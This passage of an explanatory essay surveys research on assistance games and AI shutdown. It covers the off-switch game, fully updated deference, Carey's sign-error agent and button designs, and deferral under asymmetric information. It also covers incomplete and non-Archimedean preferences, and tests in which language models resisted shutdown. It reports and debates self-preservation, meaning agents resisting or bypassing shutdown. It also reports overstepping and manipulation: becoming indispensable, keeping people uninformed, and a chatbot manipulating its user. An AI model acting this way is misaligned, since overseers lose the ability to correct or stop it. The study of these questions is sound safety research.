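AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find a good strategy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with such a guarantee, for a simpler game that the players repeat many times. In each round, the human sees their current preference and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward.

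The players have to develop a code, which is difficult. If the human taps the table when they want tea, the tap is useless until the assistant has learned what it means, and the human has little reason to keep tapping until then. The human's algorithm therefore rarely changes its strategy, which gives the assistant time to learn each one.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the players' total reward with what the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. Their algorithms guarantee at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that reward, minus a shortfall whose average per round shrinks toward zero. Halving the average shortfall takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players start with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to strategies for the assistant. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless some problems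 that computer scientists believe to be hard are easy.

The guarantee requires the human to know exactly what they want in each round, use all their past preferences to compute a plan for both players, and then carry out their own part. The assistant can use any of a broad class of standard learning algorithms. Few people would plan this way for an everyday task like getting a cup of tea, so the result tells us more about what two well-designed programs could achieve than about what an assistant could achieve with an ordinary person.

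The human's preferences may change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before the game starts. This rules out an assistant that changes what the human wants, for example by showing a cake advertisement to someone who is happy eating fruit. The paper proves fundamental limits on learning to assist well if preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

People may also discover what they like as they go, as the film viewer did. In the simulations from *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), an assistant could help most kinds of learners. But if it ignored that the person was still learning, the person could end up worse off than with no assistant.

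### When language models ask

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they like savoury food and later mentions that they have been exploring local bakeries. Should the chatbot recommend a savoury snack, ask whether their tastes have changed, or suggest one of each? Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, showed people 500 dialogues of this kind in five languages. For each dialogue, three people chose the reply they preferred.

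| What the preferred reply did | Preference clear | Preference uncertain | Preference revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on the earlier preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asked for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checked whether the preference still held | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Hedged by offering options | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Switched to a new preference | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

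When the person's preference was clear, the judges overwhelmingly wanted the chatbot to act on it. When the preference was uncertain, they chose one of the two kinds of question 55% of the time and a hedge 27% of the time. So they agreed that the chatbot shouldn't simply act on what it had heard earlier, but disagreed about what it should do instead.

Dey and colleagues then tested eight language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, in conversations with simulated users. On average, 83% of replies mainly acted on the user's earlier preference when it was clear, 59% when it was uncertain and 52% when the user had revised it. The share of replies that mainly asked for missing information was 7% when the preference was clear, and rose only to 18% when it was uncertain and 21% when the user had revised it.

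When the preference was uncertain, the models picked a suitable reply from a list of four 82% of the time, but wrote a suitable one only 37% of the time. When the researchers told them which approach to take, they followed it in 95% of replies, so they were able to ask but usually didn't choose to. Explaining the approaches, giving examples and asking the models to reason first brought no consistent improvement, though further training helped.

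These figures come from a benchmark, so they don't show how often deployed assistants stop to ask real users. They may also overstate how reckless the models are, because each reply was counted only under its main approach, and many replies that acted on the old preference also included a question or a hedge.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that agents ask too few questions because the usual training method rewards single replies that people rate highly. A rater who sees only the next message sees the delay a question causes but not the better answer it leads to. The judges in the study by Dey and colleagues also rated single replies, yet they often preferred questions when the evidence was unclear. But they didn't have to answer those questions, so their choices may understate how much a question inconveniences a user.

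## When the reason to defer runs out

Each useful answer leaves an agent less to learn from the next, so an agent that keeps asking good questions gradually loses its reason to accept being switched off. In the off-switch game, lowering the chance of harm from 30% to 1% cut the human error rate the agent would accept from 46% to 2%. When the chance was one in 10,000, the agent deferred only to a human who made fewer than about one mistake in 5,000 decisions.

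### An agent that has finished learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the *problem of fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an agent that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The agent starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer tries to switch it off, which rules out blue. If the agent now guesses between the other two, it expects to achieve half of what is possible, so it should accept the shutdown if people would achieve 60% without it. With 1,000 candidates left instead of two, it should accept even if people would achieve only 1%.

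But the agent can do better by staying on, finding out which of the two things people want, and then making it. That achieves nearly 100%. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain. The off-switch game leaves this option out because the human's decision is the only further evidence the agent can get in that game.

In an exchange that the article reproduces, Russell answered Yudkowsky that staying on to gather information is itself an action that people can allow or forbid. If staying on is certain to be harmless, nobody is worse off. If it might do harm, for example by blocking a railway line, the agent has a reason to let people decide. Yudkowsky replied that an agent stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, not when it becomes certain, and that it can foresee this point and protect itself in advance. Russell's answer seems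 right as long as people know something about the harm that the agent can't learn more easily another way.

One could also reply that a well-informed agent may be right to refuse to be switched off. If it has correctly learned that people want red paperclips and can make far more of them than people can, switching it off would be a mistake, like letting the toddler stop the driverless car. This reply works only if the agent's hypotheses included what people actually want. If people want neither paperclips nor staples, the agent will learn their favourite colour and fill the world with paperclips in that colour.

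Russell objected that this could happen only if the designers gave every other goal a probability of zero, which they should never do. Even if they left out the true goal, he argued, the agent might settle on one so close to it that people got 99.9% of the possible benefit, far more than they could achieve on their own. Yudkowsky thinks that any rule people now know how to write down would lead the agent, once it had all the evidence, to a goal so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

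According to the article, the main question is whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell's figure of 99.9% depends on small errors in the model causing only small losses, which Skalse and Abate showed is not guaranteed. A model can also be very hard to correct even if it gives no possibility a probability of zero. After thirty lunches, the agent that took the cake eater to be noisily rational put odds of 370,000 to 1 on the wrong conclusion. An order to stop buying cake, from someone who gives the right order 95% of the time, would lower those odds only to about 19,000 to 1, and ten more lunches would more than cancel the order's effect.

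Russell also defended the general approach by comparing it to computing a square root, where writing a procedure that provably finds the answer is progress over guessing the digits. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves. But people would need to switch off the agent only if the rule were flawed, and such an agent wouldn't let them fix the flaw.

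Evidence can also run out before the agent knows what the person wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that watching even a perfectly rational person may leave an agent unsure between two goals. For example, a person might walk to the kitchen by the only good route for making tea, which is also one of two equally good routes for fetching lunch. An agent that began with even odds would then assign tea a probability of two thirds. If it can learn nothing more, it acts on the average of the two goals as if that were a fixed objective. The ambiguity would disappear if people who wanted lunch deliberately took the other route.

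### A sign error

An ordinary programming mistake can exclude the true reward function from an agent's hypotheses. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which the human recommends an action at each step and the agent decides whether to take it. A safe path is worth 1. A risky path is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In 90% of cases the agent has the correct reward function. In the other 10%, a programmer's sign error makes the agent think the risky path is worth either 2 or 54.

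The faulty agent is uncertain about the reward, as Russell recommends. But it prefers the risky path in both cases, so nothing the human recommends changes its decision. It meets a path worth −50 in 5% of games, which lowers the expected reward by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever they recommend.

Carey then adds a shutdown button partway along the risky path and tries several designs.

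| Design | What the faulty agent does when the human wants it off | Best expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides whether to obey the button | Ignores it | Below 0 |
| A hard-coded rule makes the agent obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The same rule, but the agent can go round the button | Goes round it | Below 0 |
| A large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working agent | 0 |
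| Equal reward for shutting down and carrying on, and going round costs a little | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The same, but going round pays a little | Goes round it | Below 0 |

With the hard-coded rule, the human can recommend the safe path and then order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky one anyway. This yields 1 with a working agent and 0 with a faulty one. If the agent can avoid the shutdown button, it does, because it expects the human to sometimes press it by mistake. The last two designs use *utility indifference*, which Armstrong proposed in 2010. It gives the agent as much utility for shutting down as it would expect from continuing. Carey points out that an agent might well gain a little by avoiding the button, for example by using the button's parts for something else.

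Carey chose the numbers to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often such errors happen. But the game shows that the off-switch theorem depends on the agent having the right set of possible reward functions. People need an off switch most when their other safeguards have failed, and an error in the reward function is one such failure. Carey would therefore rather rely on one small module that engineers can check, and calls the theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

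Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar made an argument in 2023 about how likely a trained agent is to resist shutdown. As Thorstad explains it, they assume that training makes an agent behave well in the situations it meets, and that every reward function consistent with this is equally likely. If one of these functions leads the agent to shut down in a new situation, we can swap its reward for being off with its reward for a state the agent could keep returning to. The new function fits the training equally well, but it leads a patient enough agent to stay on. At most half of the functions therefore favour shutdown, and the share falls as the number of states the agent could keep returning to grows.

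Thorstad replies that learning doesn't leave new situations open in this way. A person who knows not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an albino snake just because they have never seen one, and current AI models also apply what they have learned to new cases. This is a good reason to reject equal odds, but it doesn't establish what the odds should be, since an agent's training may have included many examples of theft and hardly any of urgent requests to shut down.

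### When disobedience pays

Obeying every order isn't ideal either. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that if people sometimes make mistakes, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. For example, if someone prefers tea to coffee but orders coffee by mistake on 27% of mornings, an obedient robot brings the preferred drink 73% of the time. A robot that brings whatever the person has ordered most often is right about 93% of the time after nine orders.

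If the person really wants coffee after a bad night, and the robot has no information about sleep, the orders look the same as before, but all of them are correct. The obedient robot is right every morning, while the other robot, once it has settled on tea, is wrong on 27% of mornings.

Milli and colleagues examine how a robot's performance suffers when its model leaves out a feature the person cares about, as here, or misjudges how rational the person is. They suggest that robots decide for themselves when to obey but lean towards obedience. They also look for ways to detect a wrong model. In one, called policy mixing, the robot obeys for a fixed number of steps and then checks how accurately its model predicts the human's orders.

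Over enough rounds, this check should catch Carey's sign error. The faulty agent expects the human to recommend the risky path, but whenever that path is worth −50, the human would recommend the opposite. The check wouldn't help with the tea drinker, because the robot predicts 73% of the orders whether the rest come from mistakes or from bad nights. It would also fail with the cake eater, because a wrong model predicts the lunches very well. Carey objects more generally that an agent able to detect some kinds of error will still resist correction of the kinds it can't detect.

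### When each side knows something different

An agent may have a reason to bypass the human even if its beliefs are sound and the human never errs. In an example by Garber and colleagues, a person asks an agent to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of the operating system, and the agent knows which version its code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

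| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so they refuse. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so they agree. The expected value of always asking is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

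The agent does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, where a mistake would do more harm. Legacy code then contributes (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. The person allows modern code only on version 2.0, which contributes 5/4 = 1.25. The total is 1.75, and no other pair of strategies does as well.

With full information, the pair could run the code only when it matched the computer, for an expected value of 2. The agent could always ask and the pair would still achieve this value if the agent first told the person which type of code it had. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss if it can pass on everything it has observed, or if the person already knows everything the agent knows. If instead the agent knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer.

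Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a second version of the game, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and there are again two types of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the agent should always ask, which is worth 1. If they can see the whole number, the agent should run code A without asking and ask only about code B, which is worth 4/3. Always asking would be worth only 7/6, because the person couldn't tell which type of code the agent was asking about. Under the better strategy, the person can infer from the question that the agent has code B.

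Giving the agent less information or letting it send more messages can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message turns an agent that always asks into one that almost never does. Most of these effects remain if the person ignores what the agent's decision to ask reveals. Giving such a person more information can even leave them worse off, which could give the agent a reason to keep them uninformed.

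In all these games, people gain on average when the agent follows the best strategy, so avoiding the off switch isn't a malfunction. Garber and colleagues point out that the shared payoff may not capture everything people care about, and they don't know how common such situations are in practice. But the conditions for always deferring seem hard to meet with a very capable agent, which may know far more than it can explain in the time people have to decide.

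### Agents that would rather not listen

The agents discussed so far would accept free information, but Neth's first doubt about the off-switch game is that some agents might not value learning. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20, and the human overseeing the agent is wrong 30% of the time. If the human orders the agent to stop, the chance that the action is good falls to 79.4%. An agent that maximises expected value would still value the action at about +3.8, so it would carry on, but it would lose nothing by listening to the human.

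A more cautious agent might start from the worst outcome and multiply each possible improvement by the square of its probability. It would value acting at −20 + 0.9² × 30 = 4.3. After an order to stop, it would value acting at −20 + 0.794² × 30, or about −1.1, so it would obey. But if it planned to listen and obey, it would end up with at least 0 in 97% of cases and with 10 in 63%. Before hearing anything, it would value that plan at −20 + 0.97² × 20 + 0.63² × 10, or about 2.8. This is less than 4.3, so it would act at once to avoid hearing an order it would obey.

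Designers could avoid this by building agents that maximise expected value, but they often have good reasons to make agents more cautious than that, as in inverse reward design.

Neth's second doubt is that an agent may value learning but not be sure it will learn what people want. Someone may have misled the person at the switch, for instance. Suppose the agent thinks an order either reflects the human's preferences perfectly or is no better than a coin toss. If an action has a 1% chance of harm, with the same payoffs of +10 and −20, the agent will wait for the order only if it is more than 96% sure that the order will reflect the human's preferences.

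### Reasons to stop that do not depend on doubt alone

Thorstad thinks people have overstated these difficulties, because an urgent request to stop is evidence of danger. Thorstad compares an agent that changes its mind after such a request to a dog that would like to eat something nasty off the ground but drops it when told to. An agent might also care about the request for its own sake. Thornley's theorem assumes that an agent cares about the results of interfering with its shutdown button but not about the interference itself. But an agent that respects people's wishes would distinguish ignoring a request from never having received one.

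Thorstad argues that an agent would resist even an emphatic warning of catastrophe only if it were badly confused about human preferences or hardly cared about them, and that nobody has shown this to be likely. But Carey's faulty agent is confused in just this way. When ordered to stop, it still thinks that carrying on is worth either 2 or 54. Thorstad's defence therefore shows that resistance isn't inevitable, but it can't replace a safeguard for when training or programming goes wrong.

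Thornley's own proposal is to give agents incomplete preferences. The agent would prefer some runs to others of the same length, but would have no preference between a longer run and a shorter one, even if the longer one offered an extra coin. An agent that found the two runs equally good would instead choose the longer one for the extra coin, which is the weakness Carey found in utility indifference.

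Cullen and colleagues trained such agents in grid worlds where pressing a button delays shutdown. They scored an agent's neutrality by how evenly it spread its runs over the possible lengths, and its usefulness by the share of the available coins it collected in a run of a given length. The agents scored close to the maximum on both. But if a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100, a perfectly neutral agent collects 50.5 on average, while one that always delays shutdown collects 100. Both get full marks for usefulness. Thorstad objects to this loss, which has no upper limit. Neutrality also gives the agent no reason not to press the button, and a perfectly neutral agent presses it in half of its runs.

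Benavoli and colleagues instead give shutdown instructions strict priority over everything else. They first consider a bonus for obeying the human's instruction to shut down or stay on. Since the agent gets no bonus just for being off, it has no reason to cause its own shutdown. But if the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 10, eleven tasks are worth more than obedience. An infinite bonus would fix that, but the agent could no longer tell a better task from a worse one, because infinity plus 2 is no larger than infinity plus 1.

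They propose scoring each option with two numbers, one for following the shutdown instruction and one for the task. The agent compares the second numbers only if the first ones tie. They call such preferences non-Archimedean, because no number of completed tasks can outweigh one act of obedience. They recommend building in the first number and learning only the second from people's choices. If the record doesn't show whether people had asked for a shutdown, an agent that tried to learn both numbers would adopt whatever most people preferred, and would either resist shutdown or seek it.

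Describing this priority to a language model does not guarantee that the model will follow it. In the shutdown tests by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad reviews, asking models to allow the shutdown lowered resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Even when told that this instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction", Grok 4 resisted 2% of the time. According to Benavoli and colleagues, most models resisted more when the request to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to outrank user messages.

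Strict priority would protect people from Carey's faulty agent once they had ordered it to shut down, because a wrong estimate of the task's value could no longer outweigh the order. But in the model by Benavoli and colleagues, the human has already decided whether to order a shutdown when the agent acts, so the model doesn't cover an agent that prevents the order by keeping the human happy or badly informed. Strict priorities also work poorly with small risks. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with an absolute rule against killing could never drive a car. They consider shutdown easier because the instruction is clear, but an agent that was never certain whether someone had asked it to stop might put checking ahead of all its work.

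*Human Control*, which Carey wrote with Tom Everitt, defines what an agent would have to do before the shutdown order as well as after it. Besides being obedient and ensuring that the human is vigilant, the agent must be *cautious*, meaning that people could switch it off at any time without ending up worse off than a neutral baseline. Otherwise an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, if it had taken over a hospital's records and nobody else could read them, even a vigilant human would not switch it off. The paper proves that an agent that meets all three requirements does no harm on average.

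These conditions are stricter than asking the agent to shut down whenever it should. In the paper's main example, a chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction about whether to end the conversation, then does the opposite. The conversation ends exactly when the user would want it to, so the chatbot does shut down whenever it should. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, they would be better off without it. Carey and Everitt prove that only an obedient agent that ensures vigilance leaves people at least as well off as switching it off would, however their preferences change, as long as they don't become less vigilant.

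Carey and Everitt also give an algorithm that maximises the reward subject to the three conditions. But caution and vigilance depend on what is actually good for the human, and an agent that knew this could do it with little need for instructions. They suggest approximations, such as favouring actions with small or reversible effects, or having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, but they expect that some existing methods will not ensure vigilance every time.

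Obedience is the only one of the three conditions that doesn't depend on human values, but it still requires a definition of shutdown. Cutting the power is enough for a coffee machine. It could be dangerous for a system that runs an electricity grid, and it would do little to stop one that had already handed its work to other agents.
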